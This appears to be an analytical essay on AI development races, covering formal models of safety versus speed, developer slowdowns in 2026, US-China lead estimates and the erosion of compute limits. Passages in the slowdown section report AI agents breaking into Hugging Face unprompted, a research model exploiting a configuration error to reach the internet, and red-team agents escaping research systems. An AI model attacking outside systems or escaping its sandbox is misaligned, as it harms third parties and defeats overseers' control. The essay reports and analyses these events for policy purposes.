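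This test works only in hindsight, because nobody knows the latest delay until the follower arrives. The gap between a developer's best internal model and the best one available to outsiders could provide an earlier sign. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* When METR published its report on 5 November, the oldest had been private for at least three months. The internal models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, though someone looking only at public models could still argue this, as Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

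Cunningham and colleagues' estimate gives a rough idea of how much such a gap would affect research productivity. Other things being equal, a developer whose private model is 5 points better than anything its rivals can use would be about 54% more productive at research if each point raises productivity by 9%, compounded, and twice as productive if each point raises it by 15%.

A growing gap between a developer's internal and released models is not enough to show that its lead is compounding. The developer may be holding a model back for safety testing without using it for research, and its rivals may have private models that are just as good. Stronger evidence would be that the leader uses its own models to build their successors, and that its lead over rivals' internal models, measured in months, grows with each generation.

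METR examined only Anthropic, so it could not compare companies. Evaluators with similar access to several companies could run the same tests on each company's best internal model every few months. They could then publish how many months apart the models are without revealing how any of them work.

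## Whether easy replication makes developers race faster or slower

When rivals can easily build a comparable AI system, more developers can join a race, which gives each of them a reason to hurry. But the winner also has less time before the others catch up, so coming first is worth less and developers have less reason to rush.

### More racers for a smaller prize

A made-up example shows both effects. Several equally good developers are racing to release a new kind of model, and the first to do so earns an extra $1 billion a month until a rival matches it. If they all test their models for safety, each of the n developers has a 1/n chance of being first. A developer that skips the tests while the others carry them out raises its chance to 90%. It gains:

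Gain = (0.9 − 1/n) × months until a rival catches up × $1 billion

| | 12 months | 7 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | $4.8 billion | $2.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Five developers | $8.4 billion | $4.9 billion | $2.1 billion |

Suppose there are two developers at first, and the winner can expect 12 months alone. If easier replication only adds three more developers, the gain from skipping the tests rises from $4.8 billion to $8.4 billion. If it also cuts the winner's time alone to 3 months, the gain falls to $2.1 billion. The two effects cancel out when the winner's time alone is just under 7 months. If all n developers skip the tests, each again has a 1/n chance of winning, so none of them gains from taking the risk.

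It also matters which system rivals can copy. A rival that can copy today's models becomes a serious competitor to build the next one. Winning becomes less valuable only if rivals can copy that next system soon after it appears. The worst case is probably that current models are easy to copy but the system everyone is racing to build is not, for example because its owner could gain a decisive strategic advantage within weeks, before rivals could copy it. Many developers would then be racing, and winning would still be very valuable.

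### How the number of teams changes the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest formal models of such a race, in which n teams try to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

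A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. One team then considers lowering its safety by a small amount, ε:

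- **Benefit:** its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s, while letting another team win is worth s(1 − e), so the benefit is ε × s × e / μ.
- **Cost:** its AI becomes more dangerous by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, so the cost is ε/n.

The teams are in equilibrium when the two are equal, which gives:

s = μ / (e × n)

Risk of disaster = 1 − μ / (e × n)

Every team chooses complete safety if μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is at least e × n, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while cutting a corner still raises its chance of winning by the same amount.

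A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of s = x / (e(n − 1) + 1), or complete safety if that is above 1. Weak teams therefore take the biggest risks. If everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams, Δ, matters. The second team can overtake a leader with safety s by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from overtaking. It has no reason to do this if letting the leader win gives it at least as much, s(1 − e). The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

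With μ set at 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, two teams have a 3% risk and five have about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

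In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because a team can't react to being weak or having a close rival if it doesn't know about either. The risk is usually higher when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own, but not always. With two teams, μ at 1 and e at 0.5, it is 42% when all capabilities are public and 56% when teams know only their own.

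Armstrong and colleagues don't model what happens after a team wins, but easy replication would plausibly reduce the enmity between teams (e) as well as raise the number of teams (n), since losing matters less to a team that can soon have the same AI. When teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, e and n affect the risk only through their product, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1. If easier replication increased the number of teams from two to five, it would therefore make the race safer only if it reduced enmity by more than 60%. That might be realistic for companies competing for customers, but it is less realistic for a government that fears what its rival would do with the AI, because getting a copy later would not remove that fear.

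The model also leaves out disasters caused by followers. In the model, once the first AI works, the race is over and everybody is safe, even if a less careful team was only a week behind.

### When a follower gets closer

Replication also changes how far apart the racers are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) examines this with a model of two states racing to deploy a risky technology, such as an AI weapon.

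Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its level. More capable versions are more likely to win the race. A state runs a higher risk of disaster if it deploys a version at its own level than if it deploys one a level below, which it understands better. A state that reaches level 3 can deploy safely. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both of them −1. If nobody ever wins, both get something between 0 and −e.

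Whether a laggard at level 1 gambles depends on how much it minds losing and how good its chances are. To simplify, suppose that it will certainly lose if it waits or if its attempt fails. Waiting gives it −e. If it deploys, it causes a disaster with probability δ, the attempt fails harmlessly with probability σ, and otherwise it wins. Deploying therefore gives it −δ − σe, which is better than waiting if:

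e × (1 − σ) > δ

Suppose δ is 11% and the attempt has a 30% chance of ending the race, through either victory or disaster. With an enmity of 0.6, the left side is 0.18, so the laggard deploys. With an enmity of 0.3, it is 0.09, so the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up to level 2, it can deploy an equally capable system at a much lower risk, perhaps 1%, because it understands the system better by then.

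In the full model, closing the gap can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous:

- **Very low enmity, or little chance of success:** neither state deploys until it is safe, so the gap doesn't matter.
- **Moderate enmity, or a laggard with modest chances:** the laggard was staying out, and it starts taking risks once it catches up.
- **High enmity and a capable laggard:** the laggard was already gambling, and it becomes more careful once it catches up.

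Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner. A runner who is level with the leader has a good chance of winning without cheating, and one who is far behind gives up. The runner most tempted to cheat is a little way behind and desperate to win. The researchers prove this pattern only for certain ranges of risk and technological progress, and when there is more than one equilibrium, they consider the safest. The pattern also holds with three states, though for some intermediate values the safest arrangement is two leaders and one laggard.

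A capable, frustrated follower might not become more careful if it could copy the leader. In the model, a state catches up by learning, which makes it better at both building the technology and using it safely, but a developer that steals or distils an AI model can get the capability without the understanding needed to use it safely. In the inequality above, that would raise the left side and leave the right side unchanged, giving the follower more reason to gamble. The Frontier Model Forum's warning that distillation can leave out a model's safety measures is consistent with this.

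Making a technology safer can also increase the total risk. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, the laggard stays out of the race as long as deploying the most powerful version it can build carries a risk above about 17%. When the risk falls slightly below that, the laggard joins in and the total risk rises. Further safety improvements reduce the total risk, because both states are already deploying the most powerful versions they can.

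### When two firms would hold back by themselves

Soon after Amodei called for developers to slow down, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026) examined when two firms interested only in profit would do so without a government making them. In the model, each firm chooses at every moment a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum), and its capability is the sum of all its development so far.

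A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, g, which is also between 0 and 1. It stands for progress in safety research and in society's preparations. As long as both firms are at or below the threshold, there is no danger. If the more capable firm goes above it, both face a hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster is likely to occur. The hazard never falls as the distance grows, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then each firm earns:

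Profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. Pacing here means keeping level with the threshold.

Suppose that the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ, and that firms discount future profits at a rate r. If the firms start level with each other and with the threshold, each firm's future is worth:

Both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

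Both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth more to both if λ is above (1 − g)(α − β). But a firm whose rival is going to race anyway faces a different choice. It suffers from the rival's progress whatever it does, so slowing down costs it (1 − g)α in growth, without the benefit of a slower rival. It will slow down only if λ is above this higher figure. These two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. The numbers below use α = 2 and β = 1:

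| Region | Hazard if g = 0.5 | Hazard if g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Only racing is an equilibrium | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
| Racing and pacing are both equilibria | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Only pacing is an equilibrium | Above 1 | Above 0.2 |

The table compares always racing with one form of pacing, in which a firm that is behind races until it catches up and the leader may wait for it. If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.

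The middle region is a trust dilemma, like the one Katzke and Futerman describe between states. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with g at 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing together is worth 0.400 and racing together is worth 0.345. A leader that slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, so it does better to race too.

Pacing is easier when AI is more dangerous, when firms are more patient, and when safety research moves faster. Faster research helps because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. However, the firms in the model know what the hazard is and agree about it, unlike real developers. A developer that thinks the danger is slight will behave as if it were in the top row.

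In the model, firms can't copy each other. Both have the same maximum speed, so a follower never catches a leader that keeps racing. If followers could copy the leader, a firm that broke away would keep its lead for less time, so it would have less reason to break away. In this respect, easy replication would probably help two firms pace themselves.

### Why hidden progress makes holding back harder

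Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it, to allow for models that developers use internally before release. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before the rival finds out. The rival can then start racing too, but it never recovers the lost ground.

The lag makes no difference in the top region, where firms don't pace, or in the bottom one, where pacing is an equilibrium. In the middle one, as long as the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, and only about 0.20 at 0.7. The units don't correspond to months or years, but the comparison shows that firms with a weaker reason to pace can tolerate much less secrecy.

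Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for embedded evaluators such as METR. If evaluators report a firm's progress before it deploys a model, its rivals can respond sooner, so the firm gains less by breaking away.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams were safest when they knew nothing about one another, but the two models differ in how teams can respond to what they learn. In Armstrong's model, each team chooses only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives it a reason to cut corners. In the newer model, firms watch each other continuously and can start racing if one tries to pull ahead. Information about rivals is therefore most useful when developers already expect each other to hold back. Without that expectation, an evaluator's report that a rival is close behind could make the leader hurry.

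### How much faster several laboratories go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a working paper from November, calculates how many months a race might save, which none of the models above does. In its scenario, three laboratories start with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. It always spends 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any laboratory would wipe out the value of all of them. Each one's payoff is:

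Chance that no catastrophe occurs × discount for late arrival × (B + Π × chance of winning the prize)

B is the value of the laboratory's business, and Π, the prize for commercial leadership, is worth three times B. Each month of head start raises a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 8%, so a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5.

A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that reduces the cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the whole period, by at least:

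N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. κ measures how much a month's head start matters, 0.075, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, 0.5. With three laboratories, the first part is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every laboratory, they all arrive together, so none gains a head start. The industry also counts the whole risk, while each racing laboratory counts only its own third, so the industry accepts another month of delay for a risk reduction of only 0.25%.

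| | Compute spent on capability research | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three racing, head start matters half as much | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Three under a common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

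Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on research. Because these inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates, the calculation shows how much slower laboratories would go under a common rule if a race took 18 months, but it is not evidence that a race would take that long.

The 69 months also depend on an almost complete halt to capability research while the laboratories' compute doubles every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold by the end. The laboratories would slow down this much partly because the model leaves out the revenue and public benefits that better AI would bring in the meantime. If Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule cuts it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain.

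The table shows that easy replication can speed up the race by adding laboratories and slow it down by making a head start less valuable. A fourth laboratory raises the required reduction in hazard from 8.3% to 10.6%. By the same formula, lowering κ by about a quarter would bring it back to 8.3%. If easier copying brought in the fourth laboratory, it could also lower κ by more than that, leaving the race slower than before.

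The effect of adding laboratories depends on how they change the total danger. Gan's main version assumes that the total at a given speed stays the same, so each of four laboratories contributes a quarter. If each newcomer adds as much danger as the others, the incentive to hurry peaks at three laboratories and then weakens. Individual laboratories may slow down, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan examines, up to five laboratories. Gan also assumes that every newcomer brings its own compute. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead divide a fixed amount of resources among the developers, and Gan reports that they also find that having more developers increases the emphasis on speed.

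If only one laboratory slows down, the risk falls much less than under a common rule. When one cuts its research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two respond by cutting theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the common rule's. Most of this reduction comes from the first laboratory's own slowdown, since the chance would have fallen to about 61% even if the others hadn't reacted.

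Laboratories are also less likely to follow a rival's example of slowing down when there are many of them. Gan finds that when one laboratory slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if Π/B, the value of the prize divided by the value of each laboratory's business, is greater than N × (N − 2), where N is the number of laboratories. Otherwise they speed up if they can. The condition always holds with two laboratories. With three, the prize has to be worth more than 3 times each laboratory's business, and with four, more than 8 times.

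Like the states in Stafford and colleagues' model, the laboratories in Gan's model offset part of any safety improvement by taking more risk. If all three use 25% of their compute for safety instead of 5%, they also raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, the most they can. The chance of catastrophe then falls only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed.

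### Whether sharing everything ends the race

Gan finds one other way to slow the race to the pace of the common rule, which is for every laboratory to publish all its capability findings immediately. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), instead expected sharing to make the race tighter.

In Gan's version, the laboratories share one frontier because they publish their research. Any laboratory's research brings forward everyone's arrival by the same amount, so nobody can get ahead and the prize no longer rewards speed. The research also adds to a danger they all share. Each laboratory's research changes the arrival date and the danger in the same proportion as everyone else's, so each laboratory weighs the two as the whole industry would.

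Bostrom used "openness" to mean releasing code and publishing ideas as soon as practicable. He pointed out that developers would still have different amounts of compute and data. More of them could work near the frontier, but each would be building its own system, and one would still finish first.

He gave the example of a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test once the rest of the AI is working. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and remain ahead, but one with a month's lead has to choose between building the mechanism and staying in first place. If many competitors are close to the frontier, at least one will probably be willing to go ahead without it.

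The two papers differ because Gan's model assumes that developers who share their findings also finish at the same time, so no one can win by finishing first. In Bostrom's account, one developer still finishes first, so sharing shortens the leader's lead without removing the reward for being first. A little sharing could therefore make a race worse, even if complete sharing would end it.

Gan recognises that real releases fall short of the ideal, because developers publish late, keep some research private, and have foreign rivals who can read what they publish. Even a short delay restores some of the incentive to race. With the scenario's numbers, a laboratory that gained six months on two equal rivals by keeping a discovery private would have a 44% chance of winning the prize instead of 33%.

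Bostrom's account is closer to the present situation, in which the leading American developers keep their best models private and some developers have far more chips than others. To get Gan's result, developers would have to publish everything and ensure that nobody could turn a shared discovery into a finished system before the others. They would need something very like a common rule, and someone to check that everybody followed it.

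Stafford and colleagues think openness could speed up a race or slow it down. Two bitter rivals with the same knowledge may take fewer risks than if one were behind. But openness could also let countries that had no chance of winning compete from behind, and a leader that expects to lose its advantage soon may take greater risks before that happens.

### What a fixed number of developers leaves out

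All four models fix the number of developers before the race begins, so they don't include newcomers joining partway through, which easy replication would allow. Armstrong and colleagues vary the number of teams between races, and Gan does the same with laboratories. Stafford and colleagues include a version with three states, while Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms.

Pilz, Heim and Brown warned that a long slowdown gives newcomers time to arrive. If, as before, a dollar buys twice as much effective training every year, a system that costs $1 billion to train at the start would cost about $350 million after 18 months and about $19 million after 69 months. The common rule that works so well for Gan's three laboratories would have to bind many more by the end of a long slowdown, including some that didn't exist at the start.

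A newcomer may also have less to lose. In Gan's model, three laboratories hold back partly because a catastrophe would destroy their existing businesses. When the prize makes up three quarters of the industry's value instead of half, all three spend as much as they can on capability research. A start-up with almost no existing business would be an extreme case. The threat that keeps Fudenberg and Koh's firms pacing would also affect it less, because it has few profits to lose in a race.

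On the other hand, fewer newcomers may want to enter if the winner can't keep its advantage. Bostrom notes a long-standing argument in economics that companies invest less in research when others can quickly use the results. The same applies to a newcomer's investors, who would compare the cost of catching up with what the company could earn afterward. Easier replication reduces both the cost and the earnings.

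## Whether restraint can survive refusals and newcomers

OpenAI and Anthropic both held something back in 2026, so there is now some evidence of what rivals do when a leading developer slows down. It covers less than a year, and none of the delays was long.

### Who slowed down in 2026

| Developer | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June | The model's hacking ability |
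| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run, and some research use of its best models | Several weeks, to late August | Its agents had attacked another company |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | A model had reached the internet |
| Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November | Better security and alignment |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Time to study the model |

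In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The new policy restrains the company least when the race is closest, since Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor.

Of the five delays, holding back Mythos may still have set its developer back the most. Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post otherwise scathing about the company.

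OpenAI's first pause followed an accident in July, when a swarm of AI agents it was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack the company. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed jobs one at a time before letting them restart, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The largest planned run resumed on 28 August. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

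Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, and employees of frontier laboratories made a similar appeal in an open letter. Alberto reports that Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, but mentions no such promise from Musk or Hassabis.

Politicians were less keen. Trump refused, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in Beijing's state-run Global Times, quoted experts who saw both American positions as attempts to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that "no company will actually slow down" and said each wanted only the others to do so.

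OpenAI paused training again within days, after one of its research models exploited a configuration error on about 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to try to escape from its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some of these flaws had let agents move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, after fixing the flaws.

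The American and Chinese governments took small steps in late September, but none of them requires anyone to slow down. On September 25, the United States announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for discussing AI incidents. China's statement called it simply an AI dialogue. On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House Accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as an agreement by the companies to police themselves.

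Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from November to January, which some reports at the end of November described as a pause. Mynavi News notes that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was transferring more than 100 others. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue past January if the safeguards were still not good enough. Anthropic also said it had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems.

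Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. Investors already knew about the delay, because the company had disclosed it in October in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The prospectus is the better evidence, since a false statement there carries legal risk, and even Tech Trenches concludes that something did change.

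### Whether anyone followed

None of these delays shows one developer slowing down because another had done so. OpenAI was reacting to its own accidents. Amodei urged every company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, so OpenAI's accident may have influenced Anthropic's later decision. But Anthropic would then have been learning from a rival's mistake rather than slowing down in return for the rival's restraint.

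OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that it had paused in September at "a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the problem that led to the pause. The model must have been almost finished by then, so its release isn't evidence that Anthropic would have refused to slow its training. But OpenAI's customers could see a rival's new model while OpenAI was repairing its systems.

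Inviting evaluators in did spread from one company to another. A company gives up much less by doing this than by stopping a training run, and one that has accepted evaluators has an interest in its competitors doing the same.

Ma's prediction was too strong, since two companies did slow down. He has a stronger case that neither wants to slow down alone for long. After their delays, both asked for rules that would bind their rivals. A sincere company in a trust dilemma would do this, but so would a cynical one in a prisoner's dilemma.

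The delays were short compared with the American lead over China, but the leading American companies are so close that six weeks could easily determine which of them is first. So for delays of this length, the rivals who matter are mostly American, and an American law could bind them.

Anthropic's 14-day rule slows research even less than the delay to pretraining does. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on Epoch's index makes AI research 9% more productive. If they are right and a new model scores 2 points higher than the previous one, researchers who have to use the old model for 14 days lose a little over two days' work. Amodei presents the rule as an experiment that Anthropic might extend. Because so little work is lost, the rule is more useful as a test of whether such a rule can work than as a way of slowing the company down.

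### How long a leader can slow down before it is overtaken

Suppose a follower is L months behind and keeps its old pace while the leader slows to a fraction v of its own. If they had been moving equally fast before, the follower draws level after:

Months until the follower draws level = L / (1 − v)

ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind the United States, and thinks the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not benefit from American progress. Rounding these to 7 and 14 gives:

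| American pace | China 7 months behind | China 14 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 7 | 14 |
| Half speed | 14 | 28 |
| Three quarters | 28 | 56 |
| Nine tenths | 70 | 140 |

The 7-month column assumes that copying will help Chinese developers as much when they are about to overtake the United States as it does now, which overstates its benefit. The 14-month column assumes that they rely entirely on their own work. The true figure is probably between the two, so even if American developers stopped completely, the United States would probably stay level or ahead for more than seven months.

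A developer that works at nine tenths of its usual speed for a year loses only about five weeks of progress. In his November essay, which Mowshowitz endorses, Amodei argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways of holding China back. But 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

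The formula is simplest for a short slowdown, because over several years the follower's pace would change too, as it built more chips or lost access to American models.

### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

ChinaTalk's analysis, published in December 2026, examines how Chinese developers would respond to two kinds of American restraint. In one, the government limits what companies can put into development, such as compute or the use of AI for AI research. In the other, companies develop models at full speed but hold them back longer for safety testing.

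ChinaTalk expects input limits to cost the United States a good part of its lead without losing it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute, so a developer that gives up half its compute falls back by much less than half. The relation behind the earlier estimates of distillation makes this concrete. In it, a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth 13 months, and each halving costs 3.25. The table shows the effect if American developers gave up part of their compute and Chinese developers kept all of theirs:

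| Share of compute the Americans keep | Lead from compute, in months | Chinese lag if copying saves 6.5 months | Chinese lag if copying halves the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 9.8 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| A quarter | 6.5 | 0 | 3.3 |
| A tenth | 2.2 | 0 | 1.1 |

Most safety rules would use far less than half of American compute. A rule that used 5% would set the United States back about a week. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly argued in November 2025 that safety rules would affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect was uncertain. It estimated that a tenfold advantage in compute was worth a lead of one to two years, a higher estimate than ChinaTalk's.

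The calculation is weaker for a lasting freeze than for a single cut. If American compute stopped growing while China's doubled every year, the 16-fold advantage would be gone in four years, or in two if China's doubled every six months. So ChinaTalk's conclusion holds best for a limit that still lets American compute grow, or for a temporary one.

The effect of a limit also depends on which input it restricts. Limiting the use of AI in AI research might set American developers back more than limiting chips if Chinese developers automated their own research in the meantime. The Chinese developers would have weaker models for this work, but American models would be improving more slowly. ChinaTalk's figure for compute is based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, and most of that record predates automated research.

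For delayed releases, the gap between the best American and Chinese models depends on whether it includes unreleased ones. With ChinaTalk's two extra months for unreleased models, Chinese developers are 7 months behind the public frontier and 9 months behind the private one. Suppose American companies then hold each model back for another six months:

- If Chinese progress depends on models they can use, they fall back by six months too. They are still 7 months behind the public frontier, but 15 months behind the private one.
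- If Chinese progress is independent, they stay 9 months behind the private frontier and are only 1 month behind the public one.

ChinaTalk expects the private gap to stay the same or widen. Withholding a model also prevents its answers from being resold as training data, which account bans have not done. Chinese "transfer stations" resell access to Claude through proxies abroad, and some sell customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data.

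This kind of delay could hurt the companies, because they would be selling older models and customers might find the Chinese ones nearly as good and much cheaper. The delay also doesn't slow the growth of capability, as ChinaTalk says, and a company could spend the extra months using its unreleased model to build the next one. Delaying a release protects the public from a model's users, but not from a model that escapes during testing.

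ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without first reaching an agreement with China. That seems right for a slowdown of a few months, or a permanent slowdown of a few per cent. But it doesn't follow that the United States could act alone to gain the several extra years that Lifland wants.

Politicians may not accept the calculation anyway. Qian argues that the fear of losing to China is more psychological than technical. People treat China's ambitions as if it had already achieved them and its resources as if they were already useful capabilities, so better benchmark results for American models don't reassure them. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulation. If she is right, tighter export controls may extend the American lead without making anyone more willing to use it for restraint.

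### How quickly a compute limit erodes

Because better methods keep making a given capability cheaper to reach, a limit on training compute holds newcomers back only for a time. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the time before a system needs only a hundredth as much compute is:

Years = log(100) / log(g)

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, nobody may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody monitors training runs below 10²². The time until the capability fits under each line depends on the rate:

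| Efficiency gain per year | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Using models from 2012 to 2023, they estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval alone means the limit could last from 2.8 to 7.8 years.

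The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and other researchers, which puts many different tests on a single scale. It covers newer models and more kinds of task, but it relies on outside estimates of compute because developers no longer publish how much they use.

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the two highest rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level on the Artificial Analysis index, he looked at how quickly the least compute any model had used to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold per year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was 60-fold. He warned that the analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes.

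Two earlier comparisons give a rough check. Meta matched GPT-3 after 23 months for about a seventh of the cost, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, including the effect of cheaper chips. DeepSeek's V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5 after eight months with about a seventh of the compute, which is equivalent to compute falling by a factor of about 18 a year. Epoch's compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, so the DeepSeek rate could be far off.

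The high rates measure the savings for followers reaching a level that somebody else has already reached, and some of those savings come from training on the leader's answers. If an agreement stopped everyone from building better models, followers would have no stronger model to learn from, and rules against research on new methods would slow progress further. A rate of about 3 to 6 times a year therefore seems more likely for a capability that nobody has yet. For one that already exists in a published model, 16 times a year is more plausible, and a limit on training would come too late to keep it from anyone who had downloaded the model.

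A compute limit can be lowered as training methods become more efficient. If efficiency improves 6-fold each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²³ after one year and 2.8 × 10²² after two. After three years it would have to be below 10²², where the draft has no monitoring. The rules would then apply to universities and small companies that had been free to train what they liked. Toner objects to permanent controls for this reason, and these figures support her objection. But a limit that delays newcomers for three or four years may be enough if people use the time to build defences or learn how to control the systems.

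DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and xAI also got close to the frontier within about three years of starting. If the compute needed to build a given system fell sixfold each year, a system that needed 100 times a compute limit when they started would come under that limit within the same three years.

### What inspectors can see

The amount of compute also determines how easy a project is to find. The figures below are rough. They assume that an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling:

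| Training run | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10²² FLOP | 3 | 4 kilowatts |

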